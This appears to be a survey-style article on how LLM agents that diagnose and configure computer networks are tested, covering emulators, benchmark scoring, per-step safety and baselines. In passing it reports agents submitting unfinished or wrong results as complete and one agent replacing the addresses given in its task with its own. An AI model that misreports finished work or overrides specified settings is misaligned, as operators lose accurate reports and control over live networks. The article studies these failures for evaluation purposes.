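# Experiments with AI agents that make decisions on real and emulated networks

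## Networks, agents and the places where they can be tested

A network agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools to observe a computer network, decides what to do and acts over several steps towards a goal. Operators have automated parts of this work for decades with scripts and fixed rules. An LLM can also work from loosely worded complaints, manuals and mixed measurements, and choose each step based on the last result. This freedom makes its decisions harder to predict, and a wrong decision on a live network can disconnect people outside the experiment. Researchers therefore mostly restrict agents' changes to imitation networks or equipment that carries no ordinary traffic.

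### A network of four routers

Networks carry data in packets, small blocks that each include a destination address. A router is a device that receives packets and forwards each one towards its destination. In a simple example, four routers, A, B, C and D, are joined in a square: A has links to B and C, which both have links to D. An office sits behind A and a file server behind D, so packets from the office can reach the server through B or through C. The path they follow is called a route. Each router stores only its own step of the route, in a table that lists the neighbour to which it should forward packets for each destination.

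In many networks the routers compute these tables themselves from costs that an operator assigns to the links. Suppose the link between C and D has a cost of 20 and the other three links have a cost of 10 each. The path from A to D then costs 20 through B and 30 through C, so A forwards packets for D to B. The operator can change this with a configuration command, an instruction that changes a device setting such as the cost of a link. The operator monitors the network through telemetry, the measurements and messages that devices report about themselves, such as packets sent and dropped at each port, delays and error logs.

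Suppose that the link between B and D begins to lose packets, and the operator raises its cost from 10 to 100 at both ends to move traffic away. For A, the route through C now has a much lower cost than the route through B (30 against 110). B should also stop using the direct link and send its packets for D through A and C, at a cost of 40. But the routers do not recalculate at the same instant. If B recalculates first, it forwards packets for D to A, while A, still using the old costs, forwards them back to B. The packets circulate between the two until A recalculates or until they reach their hop limit and a router discards them. Convergence is the process by which routers reach a stable and consistent set of routes after a change. During convergence, a network can perform worse than it did before the change or will afterwards.

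A more careful operator would raise the cost in two steps. At a cost of 30, A moves to C (30 against 40) while B keeps the direct link (30 against 40). Once that has settled, the operator raises the cost to 100, and B turns to A, which already forwards through C, so no loop forms. Both procedures end in the same configuration, so inspecting the final state would not reveal which one the operator used. More generally, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network and IT operations, that a wrong update order can create unsafe intermediate states even when the final state is correct.

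### One turn of an agent

When the link starts to fail, staff in the office complain that file transfers have become slow. The agent receives the complaint, a description of the network and a list of tools. It first picks a reachability test, which sends 100 packets from A to D and gets 88 replies. This shows that packets are being lost, but not where. The agent then reads the port counters and finds that B has sent 5,000 packets towards D, of which D has received 4,400. That points to the link between them. The agent proposes the two-step change of cost. Once the change is in place, it waits for convergence, checks that A now forwards to C and repeats the reachability test. If replies are still missing, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and the agent begins another turn.

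The model only produces text. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model reasons from a symptom to possible causes, then writes a tool call that names a function and its parameters, for instance to switch on detailed measurements at a particular device. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the output, which the model uses in its next round of reasoning.

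Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report a small test in *Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents*. They ran four software switches (programs that forward packets), made the link from switch s1 to switch s3 lose packets, and gave an agent built on the model DeepSeek-R1-0528 no hint of the cause. The agent tested reachability between all the attached computers. Computer h1 got ten replies out of ten from h2 and none from h3. The agent then read the counter on the port of s1 that faces s3, which showed ten packets leaving. It checked further counters and, after 15 steps in all, submitted a finding that placed the fault at s3. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, but the agent's printed explanation attributes the loss to traffic from s3 to s1, the reverse of the direction in which they describe the fault. Whether the answer is right depends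 on how precisely the experiment asks for the fault's location.

Bilal and colleagues express the loop as a control problem. At step t the network is in a state xₜ, which includes every table, queue and fault. The agent never receives xₜ itself. It receives an observation oₜ, which depends on the state with some randomness, and chooses an action aₜ from a permitted set Aₖ. The next state then follows a probability distribution:

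xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

In the four-router network, the lossy link is part of xₜ, the counter readings are oₜ, and the change of cost is aₜ. The set Aₖ consists of read-only tools, tools that can make changes, and checks that every change must pass. The formulas are useful for comparing systems, but they don't prove anything about a particular agent. They do show that changing k changes the task, even when the model stays the same.

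### Advising, asking and acting alone

An agent that advises gives its diagnosis or proposed commands to a person, who carries them out. An agent that acts with human approval can execute commands itself, but only after a person approves them. An agent that acts alone executes commands within limits people set beforehand, and a person may see only a record of them.

Published scales divide this into more levels, mostly at the upper end. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system that handles routine tasks and passes unusual ones to a person from one that works across a broader scope without approval for each action. They place a fully self-governing network above both. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out levels of "allowed autonomy". At its level for supervised agents, an action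 may go ahead without explicit approval if it is reversible or comes with some means of mitigation. Raising a link's routing metric would normally qualify, but a command that severs the only connection to a router would not.

How well a system reasons is separate from how much it is allowed to do. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Google's B4, a conventional controller that optimises traffic flow against explicit objectives and executes its decisions within a defined scope. An LLM assistant that drafts configuration changes can draw on much richer knowledge and converse with its operator, but it has less authority than B4 because it cannot commit the changes itself.

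The standards body ETSI distinguishes "autonomous" from "automated". In its *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), automation means that a task runs without human intervention, while autonomy also requires decisions free from human control and adaptation to changing circumstances. A script that raises a link's routing metric whenever losses exceed 5 per cent is therefore automation. The study describes automation as predictable and autonomy as adaptive but less predictable, which is a good reason to test autonomous systems separately.

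Telecom operators often describe a network's autonomy with levels from 0 to 5, a scale set by the industry association TM Forum. At Level 4 the system observes, analyses, decides and executes, while people still share in setting the goal. But a level applies to a defined job, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out, and most operators are between Levels 2 and 3 overall. An operator that announces Level 4 may therefore run the rest of its network at a lower level. The Australian operator NBN Co, for example, earned its Level 4 validation for one service in one domain, managing a weather condition that bends radio signals.

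### Why networks are a distinct test of decisions

An agent that makes decisions on a network has less information and fewer chances to start over than an agent that writes software. The software agent can usually run its program, watch it fail and start again from a clean copy.

This is difficult partly because telemetry gives only a partial view. Different failures can produce similar measurements, as Bilal and colleagues note, and records of individual requests often cover only a sample of them. The slow transfers in the office could come from a damaged cable, an overfull queue or a busy server. Some networks have a central controller, which *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes as maintaining a global view of the topology. That helps, but a map of the links between devices doesn't show which links are losing packets.

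The network is also shared. Suppose the link from C to D can carry 1,000 megabits per second and C's own users already send 500. If the agent moves another 600 from the office onto it, the fix causes congestion for C's users, who had no problem before. Other engineers and programs may also be changing the network, so an observation from a minute ago may no longer hold.

The effects of a change also arrive late, so an agent has to decide how long to wait before checking its work. If it checks during convergence, it may see a loop, conclude that a sound change has failed and undo it. Even if an immediate check finds no problems, it may miss congestion that appears only at the next busy hour.

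Operators also promise particular customers a level of service, so it isn't enough for packets to get through. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a guaranteed 1 gigabit per second with very low delay across a radio base station, a reserved share of the core network and an application at the network's edge. A repair that restored the connection at only 400 megabits per second would pass a simple reachability test but break that guarantee.

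Finally, the commands that manage a network often travel over the network itself. If an agent reaches D only through A and shuts down the wrong ports on A, it can no longer undo the mistake. The operator may then need a separate management connection or someone physically at the machine. Few other tasks for an AI agent carry this risk, which weakens the assumption that a configuration change can always be undone.

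### From written questions to live networks

The least realistic test is a static question. The researcher gives the model a written description of the four routers and asks which way A will forward. No network is running, so the test can't harm any users. Wang and colleagues, in the *Playground* paper, accept that one-shot tests suit many configuration problems but argue that fault-finding needs feedback, since the agent must probe, react and revise. A correct answer about A's route doesn't show whether the same model would wait for convergence before judging its work.

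A simulator is a program that uses a model of a network to compute how it would behave, without running the network's own software. It can react to an agent's actions, and a researcher can easily run it thousands of times. It is only as realistic as its model, so the agent will never encounter a software bug or a delay between routers that the model leaves out. A simulator doesn't endanger outsiders either, unless somebody relies too heavily on the results.

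An emulator runs real network software on virtual devices joined by virtual links. The four routers become four isolated programs on one computer, with the commands, error messages and routing software that an engineer would meet at work. The hardware and the users are still imitations. To keep any harm within the host computer, researchers have to ensure that neither the agent nor the virtual network has a way out of it. Wang and colleagues, who built their *Network Arena* on an emulator, acknowledge that it cannot faithfully reproduce problems that appear only at high speeds or need specialised hardware. They believe that many faults keep their cause-and-effect structure when link speeds and traffic are scaled down. This is plausible for a wrong setting, but less so for a queue that fills within microseconds.

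A physical testbed uses real routers, cables and radios, so its timing and hardware failures are real, but it carries no ordinary users' traffic and the load is usually artificial. A mistake can damage equipment or make it unavailable and spoil the work of other researchers who share it, and a badly configured radio can interfere with others nearby.

A live network, also called a production network, has real equipment, traffic and users, so an agent's mistakes can cut off people's service. Wang and colleagues consider such networks unsuitable for their kind of experiment on grounds of safety, privacy and reproducibility. Reproducibility is a problem because even an operator willing to accept the risk cannot recreate earlier traffic to give a second agent the same problem.

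A digital twin is a model of a live network that is regularly updated with data from it. The model may be a simulator or an emulator, so a digital twin has no fixed place in this order. An agent can try a change on the twin before anyone applies it to the live network. The reliability of the trial depends on how closely the twin matches the network. If the twin is missing one recent change, a harmful command can appear safe.

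LLM systems with more authority to act have tended to be tested in less realistic settings. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated LLM systems for network and IT operations. Eight could only read and analyse, and six of those worked with connections to production systems. Five could propose or execute limited changes, and four of those were evaluated in a controlled setting such as a testbed. None of the 13 demonstrated broad control without a person in the loop under independent assurance. The sample is small, but it suggests that operators are sensibly cautious, which makes it hard to get realistic evidence about agents that can make changes.

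Three questions follow. How do agents make decisions when diagnosing or changing a network? What can go wrong when they do this on live networks? How can researchers experiment with such decisions safely and in a way that others can repeat?

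## How an experiment on an agent's decisions is designed

Before running an agent, a researcher has to decide what state the network starts in, what the agent may do and what counts as success. Success is the hardest to define, because many different commands can lead to the same working network. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates test problems for network agents and uses the same notation for every problem. It is separate from Wang and colleagues' *Network Arena*.

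### States, actions and execution

S is the set of states that the network can be in, and A is the set of actions. Each action has operands, so "shut down a port" needs the name of a port. The execution function E takes the current state and an action and gives the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ)

When the network is emulated, E is the emulator, which runs the command and changes the virtual network. A command that only reads information does not change the state. If the state of the four-router network includes only whether each of its four links is up or down, S has 16 members.

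Bilal and colleagues' version of the loop gave a probability distribution over next states. E gives a single next state, which is a simplification because, even in an emulator, two runs of the same command can briefly differ if the routers recalculate their tables in a different order.

### Reaching a target and undoing a fault

In a constructive task, the agent has to bring the network into a stated target state. For example, a data centre user might ask for a new switch in a particular block. To generate such a task, Zhou and colleagues' software picks a starting state and a sequence of reference actions. It executes the actions and stores the result as the target, so the right answer exists before the agent sees the question. A template then turns the request into ordinary language.

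In a reactive task, the software introduces a fault into a healthy network, for example by disabling a port, removing an address or adding a wrong route. The agent sees the symptoms but not the commands that caused them, and it has to restore the network.

Zhou and colleagues score reactive tasks by whether the network's behaviour is restored, because comparing the agent's commands with a list of expected ones can give the wrong result. Suppose the researcher has disabled B's port towards D. One agent reopens the port with a different command from the one the researcher would have used, and another restarts B. Both repairs work, but the comparison would reject at least one of them. It could also accept the right commands in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues saw an agent fail because it assigned an address to a port before activating it.

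The same reasoning applies to many tasks in which an agent builds something. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that configure emulated routers, and measures both behaviour and textual similarity to a reference configuration. With "thinking" mode switched on, which makes the model reason at length before acting, deepseek-v4-flash fully solved 79.4 per cent of tasks, up from 65.6 per cent. Its similarity score fell slightly, from 0.759 to 0.739, so judging by similarity alone would have made thinking seem harmful.

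A behavioural score covers only the behaviour being measured. NetArena's routing tasks check whether every computer can reach every other, but one fault in its catalogue only adds delay. Test packets may well get through a slow network, so an agent could pass without repairing anything.

### Correctness, per-step safety and latency

Zhou and colleagues score correctness as 1 or 0. Write ŝ for the state in which the agent leaves the network and s* for the target, which in a reactive task is the healthy state before the fault:

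Correct = 1 if ŝ ≡ s*, and 0 otherwise

The sign ≡ means "equivalent", and the researcher defines equivalence for each task. It may require an identical map of devices, or only that all connections work again.

Per-step safety covers the whole run. C is the set of constraints on the task, and sₜ ⊨ C means that the state after step t satisfies them:

Safe = 1 if sₜ ⊨ C for every t from 1 to T, and 0 otherwise

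Suppose the researcher has shut B's port towards D in the four-router network. The office can still reach the file server through C. The constraint is that no connection that worked at the start may stop working. An agent then takes five steps.

| Step | Action | Links down afterwards | Can the office reach the server? | Constraint met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the port status on A | B–D | Yes, through C | Yes |
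| 2 | Shuts A's port towards C | B–D and A–C | No | No |
| 3 | Reads the port status on B | B–D and A–C | No | No |
| 4 | Reopens A's port towards C | B–D | Yes, through C | Yes |
| 5 | Reopens B's port towards D | None | Yes, through B | Yes |

The network ends in its healthy state, so correctness is 1. The constraint fails after steps 2 and 3, so per-step safety is 0. An agent that read B's port status first and then reopened the port would score 1 on both.

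If the constraint required all four links to be up, the network would violate it from the start, and an agent would score 0 even if its first action was to read a counter.

Per-step safety does not measure how long an outage lasts. An outage of two steps and one of twenty both score 0, and a step has no fixed length. If the model takes 30 seconds over each turn, the office above loses its server for about a minute. The formula also uses the network's state only after each action, so it can miss a loop that forms and clears during convergence unless the emulator measures traffic continuously. An agent that never changes anything gets a perfect safety score in this example, so the score means little without a measure of correctness.

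Zhou and colleagues define latency as the number of commands the agent uses together with the time from request to completion. The agent in the table used five commands when two would have been enough. But Zhou and colleagues measure latency in two different ways across their three applications. For routing faults and for faulty access rules between the services of an online shop, it is the number of rounds. For data-centre planning, it is the running time of the program that the LLM writes, excluding the time the LLM took to write it.

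The applications also define safety differently, so their safety scores are not comparable. In the planning task, safety means that the resulting map obeys the data centre's structural rules. In the routing task, a configuration change that fails to solve the problem lowers the safety score, even if it breaks nothing.

### What the agent may see and do

Liu and colleagues give the agent the operator's request and a description of the topology, but not the reference configuration or the tests. The agent can find out more by using its five actions: retrieve a device's configuration, apply configuration commands, run a diagnostic command, wait to give the routers time to converge, and submit the result. Liu and colleagues kept the list short partly to make failures easier to attribute to one kind of action.

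NetArena's routing agent has a much wider action space. It can write almost any command for the router, one per turn, and it receives new reachability results after each. Its instructions warn it not to break connections that work, so the safety score partly measures how well the agent follows this instruction. To learn how cautious the model is without being told to be, a researcher would have to remove the warning and run the test again.

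In the most restrictive designs, the agent only picks from a list. In *SlicePlanner* (2026), a system that divides a radio network's capacity between services, a separate program ranks a few candidate actions and the LLM chooses one. Choosing is much faster than composing an action, but it leaves much of the decision to the ranking program. Any explanation of a good result therefore has to consider that program as well as the LLM.

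The researcher should check that the actions on the list work. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes such a check on a mobile network before any agent took part. The experimenters raised one device's quota from 13 to 38 of the 51 available blocks of radio capacity. Instead of relying on the system's acknowledgement, they measured the rate at which data arrived, which rose from 17.0 to 43.1 megabits per second. Without this check, the researcher might blame an agent for poor results when its decisions were good but had no effect.

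Limits on turns and time keep a run from going on for ever, but they also affect the result. Liu and colleagues allow 20 turns. With the model deepseek-v4-pro and thinking switched off, the network passed every test in 85.2 per cent of runs, but the agent submitted a correct result in only 73.1 per cent. The difference, about 12 per cent of runs, consists of runs in which the network was already right when the turns ran out. Whether those runs count as successes depends on whether the experiment tests repairing networks or knowing when to stop. The best solution is to report both figures, as Liu and colleagues do.

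Hidden tests check the final behaviour, and the agent cannot see them while it works. In *NetConfArena*, each test runs a diagnostic command on a device and compares the output with a fixed condition, such as traffic for a certain destination leaving by a certain port. An agent that could read the tests might make only the tested destinations work. Hiding the tests prevents this but doesn't make them complete. Liu and colleagues test for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it, and they acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes to places where they don't belong.

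The last choice is what to record. Liu and colleagues keep the full trajectory,

ξ = (o₀, r₀, a₀, o₁, r₁, a₁, …, o_T, r_T, a_T)

where o is an observation, r the reason that the model writes down and a the action. The record can explain a score that would otherwise mislead. Thinking made deepseek-v4-pro perform worse, and in 7.9 per cent of its runs the agent submitted without having tried to configure anything. When Liu and colleagues read those trajectories, they found that the model sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, which the interface does not allow, and submitted as soon as it received the error message. At least part of the decline therefore had little to do with knowledge of networks. The written reasons deserve less trust than the actions, because they are more text from the same model and need not describe what produced the choice.

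### Changing one thing at a time

A decision strategy is the way an agent gets from its observations to an action. To test one, a researcher holds the model, the tools and the network fixed and changes a single feature of the strategy. Liu and colleagues do this by turning thinking on and off, with the same 480 task instances, instructions and turn limit in both conditions. Zhou and colleagues vary GPT-4o's prompt. One version includes worked examples, another asks the model to reason step by step, and a third uses ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and actions.

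Experimenters can vary an agent's memory, attitude to risk and permitted actions in the same way. They can easily change more than one of these by accident, as a series of studies on negotiating agents shows.

### Studies of bias in negotiating agents

Hatim Chergui of the i2CAT Foundation in Barcelona and several colleagues study agents that bargain over network capacity. Their experiments run real language models on a simulated network. They use no radio equipment and compute the delays with a mathematical model of queues.

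One of their subjects is anchoring, the tendency of a final judgement to stay close to the first number proposed. They describe it by analogy with an optimisation problem:

a* = argmax [U(a) − γ · d(a, a₀)]

Here U(a) is the value of an allocation a, d is its distance from the opening proposal a₀, and γ is the strength of the anchor. If γ is 0, the opening proposal does not affect the outcome.

In *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), two agents divide 60 megahertz of radio bandwidth over 200 trials. Each agent represents a network slice, a share of the network reserved for one service. One slice carries ordinary mobile broadband with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, and the other carries urgent traffic with a limit of 10 milliseconds. Both agents use a small model with a billion parameters, and each consults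 a digital twin that predicts delay and energy use. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same design, but its agents also bargain over processor capacity.

With the fixed strategy, an agent first proposes the smallest bandwidth that its digital twin predicts will be sufficient. With the randomised strategy, a program draws the first proposal from a probability distribution. In the tutorial, the fixed strategy saved at most about 12 per cent of energy, while the randomised strategy saved a median of about 17.5 per cent and a maximum of 25. Both strategies stayed within the delay limits, but the randomised one saved more energy by allowing broadband delays of up to 25 milliseconds instead of about 10.

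The random openings that Chergui and colleagues credit with curing anchoring were also lower than the fixed ones, and an agent that starts by asking for less may well end up using less. If the digital twin computes that the broadband slice needs 20 megahertz, for example, the fixed strategy opens at about 20. The program for random openings first removes a 5 per cent margin, which leaves 19.0, and then draws a number that is most likely to be near 90 per cent of that, or 17.1, and can be as low as 11.4. The experiment lacks a condition with a fixed opening of 17.1 megahertz. If that condition saved as much energy as the random openings, randomness would not explain the saving.

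In the code printed in the tutorial, a program draws the random number, the prompt instructs the LLM to propose exactly that number, and the program then uses the number it drew, so the LLM has no influence on the opening. Later in the negotiation, the LLM receives instructions, set by fixed rules, to raise or lower its demand, along with a suggested step size. The experiment shows that a different opening rule saves energy in this simulation, which may be useful to an engineer, but it is weak evidence of a bias in the LLM. A more direct test would start otherwise identical negotiations at 12, 16 and 20 megahertz and check whether the final allocation rose with the opening proposal.

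A second study, *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), concerns attitude to risk. It compares agents that judge an allocation by its average delay with agents that use conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst cases. If 99 packets take 5 milliseconds each and one takes 105, the ordinary average is 6, which is below a limit of 10 even though one packet far exceeds it. In 200 simulated negotiations, the agents that used the ordinary average broke the limit for urgent traffic 11 times, and those that used conditional value at risk never did. However, the latter saved less energy, mostly between 2 and 15 per cent, compared with 26 to 30 per cent for the others.

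The direction of this result is believable, since spare capacity helps when conditions worsen. But the researchers wrote both attitudes into the program, and a conventional control algorithm adjusts the LLM's proposals towards the chosen rule. Unlike the average-based agent, the cautious one also aims for 80 per cent of the delay limit, inflates the estimated risk when the digital twin's predictions vary widely, and holds on to spare capacity for longer. An average-based agent with the same 80 per cent target might have avoided some or all of the violations. Chergui and colleagues also report a 99.999th percentile delay of 7.4 milliseconds for the average-based agent, yet 11 violations of the 10-millisecond limit in 200 trials, which is more than 5 per cent. Either the two figures measure different things or one is wrong.

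The tutorial's study of memory is better isolated. One agent controls radio bandwidth and another controls processor capacity, both built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the simulation runs with no memory, with an ordinary memory of past negotiations, or with a "debiased" memory. The debiased version ranks each stored case m by

S(m) = α · similarity + β · e^(−θ · age) + δ · failure

where "failure" is 1 if the earlier negotiation broke down or violated a limit, and 0 otherwise. With δ set to 1, past failures move up the list. Agents with ordinary memory retrieved 4.89 successes for every failure, and agents with debiased memory 0.91. This is close to a consequence of the formula. The effect on decisions is more interesting: median energy savings were 12.5 per cent without memory, 27.4 per cent with ordinary memory and 38.3 per cent with debiased memory. Chergui and colleagues also removed the terms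 one at a time, and repeated violations and failed negotiations rose by 35 per cent without the failure bonus. That is the right kind of check, although the energy comparison rests on only 30 trials.

### What to compare the agent with

The simplest baseline is to do nothing. Some faults clear by themselves when a burst of traffic ends or the routers finish converging. If 20 of 100 faults would have cleared anyway, an agent that leaves 60 networks healthy can be credited with at most 40 repairs.

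The next comparison is between the agent and a fixed rule, which an operator would otherwise use. For example, the rule might reopen any port that is unexpectedly shut. If the agent can't do better than the rule, an operator has little reason to accept its cost and unpredictability.

An agent may beat a fixed rule because of parts of the system other than the LLM, such as better measurements, a program that prepares good options or a validator (ordinary code that refuses bad actions). The experiment therefore needs a simple selector that receives the same options as the agent, at the same moments and with the same checks, and chooses at random or by a short formula. Suppose a program prepares four possible repairs and the LLM picks a successful one in 70 of 100 runs. If random choice succeeds in 65, the options were mostly good and the LLM contributed little. If it succeeds in 25, the LLM's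 choice matters much more, unless a simple formula also reaches 70. For a system like *SlicePlanner*, an obvious selector always takes the first action on the ranked list.

Chergui and colleagues compare LLM agents only with one another. They argue that specialised learning controllers suit narrow, fast tasks while LLMs suit open-ended reasoning, so comparing the two is a category error. This is a fair reason to exclude such controllers when the question is which memory works best, but it doesn't justify excluding every non-LLM baseline, because these negotiations are themselves narrow. The negotiation rules already compute a direction and a step size in each round, so it would be easy to add a program that applies the suggested step without consulting an LLM. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show how much of the energy saving is due to the LLM.

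Researchers outside networking use this kind of control routinely. *TextBandit* (2025) tests repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. Random choice found the best option 31.8 per cent of the time and the best of three standard statistical rules found it 51.1 per cent of the time, while the small model Qwen3-4B reached 89.2 per cent. Because the rules faced the same kind of choice, the difference is probably due to the LLM, although only the LLMs received feedback in words. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) covers ten board games, in which simple programs play against matched LLM opponents and choose from the same legal moves. On the study's scale, random play averaged 0.8 per cent, a fixed scoring rule 10.0 per cent and a search program 44.6 per cent. The search program could also try out moves in a simulator of the game, so it had more information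 than the LLMs.

An experiment can also separate how an LLM chooses actions from how it proposes them. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one model proposes several computer commands at each turn and a second model selects one. The selector favoured commands that do work over commands that only inspect files. This preference would matter to anyone considering the method for a network agent, because a safe repair depends largely on inspecting the network before changing it.

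Giving agents equal options is harder on a running network than in a game, because controllers also differ in how often they act. *Agentic Orchestration for SLA-Constrained Network Slicing in Programmable Mobile Data Planes* (2026) compares five controllers but notes that it cannot isolate the quality of the selector, because the controllers differ in their update schedules and permitted allocations.

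## Configuration experiments in emulated networks

In most configuration experiments, the agent has to turn a written request into commands that produce the requested behaviour, usually on several routers at once. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this in emulators. The best agent in NetConfArena configured 85 per cent of its networks correctly, and the best agent in NetAgentBench managed 24 per cent. These figures are not comparable because the models, tasks and scoring differ.

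### How NetConfArena builds its tasks

Liu and colleagues run commercial router software in GNS3, an open-source emulator, so the agent has to use the manufacturer's commands and gets the error messages an engineer would see. The agent uses the five actions already described, and hidden tests check the result.

The tasks come from manufacturers' manuals, public tutorials and practice exercises. An LLM turns each example into a structured description with a topology, a starting configuration, a reference solution and tests. Human reviewers look for mistakes, and scripts then apply the reference solution in the emulator and run the tests on it. Without this last step, an agent could pass because it misunderstood a protocol in the same way as the LLM that drafted the tests.

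The process produced 96 templates. A program fills in the router names, addresses and protocol settings to make five versions of each template, or 480 task instances. Four models attempted every instance with thinking on and with thinking off, producing 3,840 trajectories. Changing the addresses makes it harder for an agent to reuse a memorised answer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't create a new kind of problem.

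### A routing task in 19 turns

One task uses four routers in a square. Core has links to Aria and Brick, which both have links to Eason. The routers use RIP, an old protocol in which each router sends its neighbours its distance in hops from every destination. A distance of 16 means the destination is unreachable.

Three small networks are behind Core, each with its own rule. Traffic for the first must enter Core over the link from Brick. Brick must send traffic for the second along the longer path through Eason and Aria. The third must be reachable from Aria and Brick but not from Eason.

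The agent needs two kinds of setting for this. An access list selects a destination, and an offset list adds hops to the distance a router sends or receives for that destination through a particular port. To stop Aria from using its direct link to reach the first network, the agent added 5 hops to the distance Core sends to Aria. The direct path then counted as 6 hops, compared with 3 for the path through Eason and Brick. An offset of 1 would have made the direct path only 2 hops, so Aria would have kept using it.

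The agent first issued the offset command in the wrong mode. The router rejected it, and the agent corrected it on the next turn. Its more serious mistake produced no error message. To hide the third network from Eason, the agent added 16 hops to the distance that Core sends to Aria, but the new offset list replaced Core's earlier one because both applied to the same port and direction.

The agent waited 30 seconds and then checked the routes. Aria was still using its direct link for the first network and had no route to the third, while Eason could still reach the third through Brick. The agent read Core's configuration, found the collision and restored the first offset list. It then moved the rule for the third network to Eason, which needed an entry for each of its two ports. When it sent test packets to the third network, Aria and Brick got five replies out of five and Eason got none.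 The agent submitted on turn 19 of the 20 allowed.

The run passed every hidden test, although Aria had no route to the third network for part of it. Anyone behind Aria using that network would have been cut off, but Liu and colleagues score only the final behaviour. Two more rejected commands would have pushed the submission past the turn limit.

### Results by model and protocol

The test score is the average share of tests that a network passes. "Fully correct" is the share of networks that pass all of them.

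| Model | Thinking | Test score | Fully correct | Rejected actions | Submitted a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 45.5% | 12.1% |
| qwen3-8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 31.7% | 46.0% |
| qwen3-32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| qwen3-32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
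| deepseek-v4-pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 1.9% | 9.8% |

The test score overstates how well the agents perform. With thinking off, deepseek-v4-flash passed 91 per cent of tests on average but left about a third of its networks with at least one fault. An operator would care more about the share of networks with faults, since a network that meets four requirements out of five may still be unusable.

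Models differed in how far an operator could trust their reports that they had finished. About 96 per cent of submissions from deepseek-v4-pro with thinking off were correct. Thinking made the small model qwen3-8B much more likely to submit before its turns ran out, but only 17 per cent of its submissions with thinking on were correct. Both percentages exclude runs in which the agent never tried to configure anything.

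Most of the templates cover two technologies. Forty-one are for BGP, the protocol that connects the networks of different organisations, and 31 are for MPLS, which forwards packets by short labels. Another 13 cover OSPF, which computes routes from link costs. Six cover tunnels between distant sites, four cover RIP, and one covers routes that an engineer enters by hand.

Liu and colleagues rank the eight combinations of model and thinking mode within 16 narrower groups of tasks and compare each ranking with the overall one. The median correlation is 0.93, so a combination that does well overall tends to do well in most groups. Some groups contain only one template, however, and the rankings don't show which protocols are hardest because the paper doesn't report average scores for each protocol.

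The broad technology accounts for a median of only 5.7 per cent of the variation in scores. A median of 56.7 per cent is between versions of the same template, which differ only in details such as names and addresses. An agent can therefore solve a problem with one set of addresses and fail it with another, although some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Four ways to fail

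The simplest failures come from a lack of knowledge. In one task, the agent had to make a router announce several RIP routes as one summary. RIP has a command for this, but the agent used a workaround from BGP and OSPF. The summary never appeared, and the extra commands disturbed RIP settings that the task required.

Other agents hesitate for too long. In a BGP task, one agent kept checking the state of its connections and the routes it was announcing, but never finished setting up the connections, even though it had the information it needed.

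Some agents end a run early by submitting after an error message, as deepseek-v4-pro sometimes did with thinking on. One such run, on a BGP task, lasted only two turns. Other models solved the same task completely, so its difficulty does not explain the early submission.

In the last pattern, the agent changes the task. One request was for a service that joins distant sites as if they shared a local network, with link addresses beginning with 192.168. The agent replaced these with its own addresses beginning with 10. Its configuration was reasonable in itself but failed the tests that depended on the original addresses. This would be dangerous on a live network, where other equipment relies on the existing addresses. The failure is one of the easier ones to prevent because, as Liu and colleagues suggest, ordinary software could refuse any command that overwrites a value given in the task.

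Liu and colleagues present these patterns as representative but don't count how often each occurs. The stronger agents did spend more of their effort on checking. Diagnostic commands made up 52 to 59 per cent of the DeepSeek models' actions (excluding submissions and requests to read a configuration), while qwen3-8B spent much more of its effort on changes.

NetConfArena's tests can also miss damage outside the scope of the request. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, measure such damage directly, using a simulator rather than an emulator. They give agents 231 misconfigured networks with up to 754 devices. For each network, they list the properties that the correct version satisfies, then count how many of the missing properties a repair restores and how many that held before the repair it breaks.

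In one comparison, Asadli and colleagues let an agent built on GPT-5 mini check its work with the software that computes the final score. Damage to healthy properties fell from 4.4 to 1.3 per cent on their scale, but the repair score also fell, from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent. They suggest that the checks made the agent more cautious. Their simulator can examine far larger networks than NetConfArena can, but it computes only the settled routes, so it would miss a loop that forms during convergence. Liu and colleagues plan to add similar verification software to their emulator.

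### NetAgentBench and its three state machines

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) describes its experiment as three connected state machines, each a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. The first builds the network from a list of instructions and ends in either a ready state or an error state. The second represents the running network that the agent works on. The third is a controller that starts the construction, lets the agent take its turns, checks the network and computes the score.

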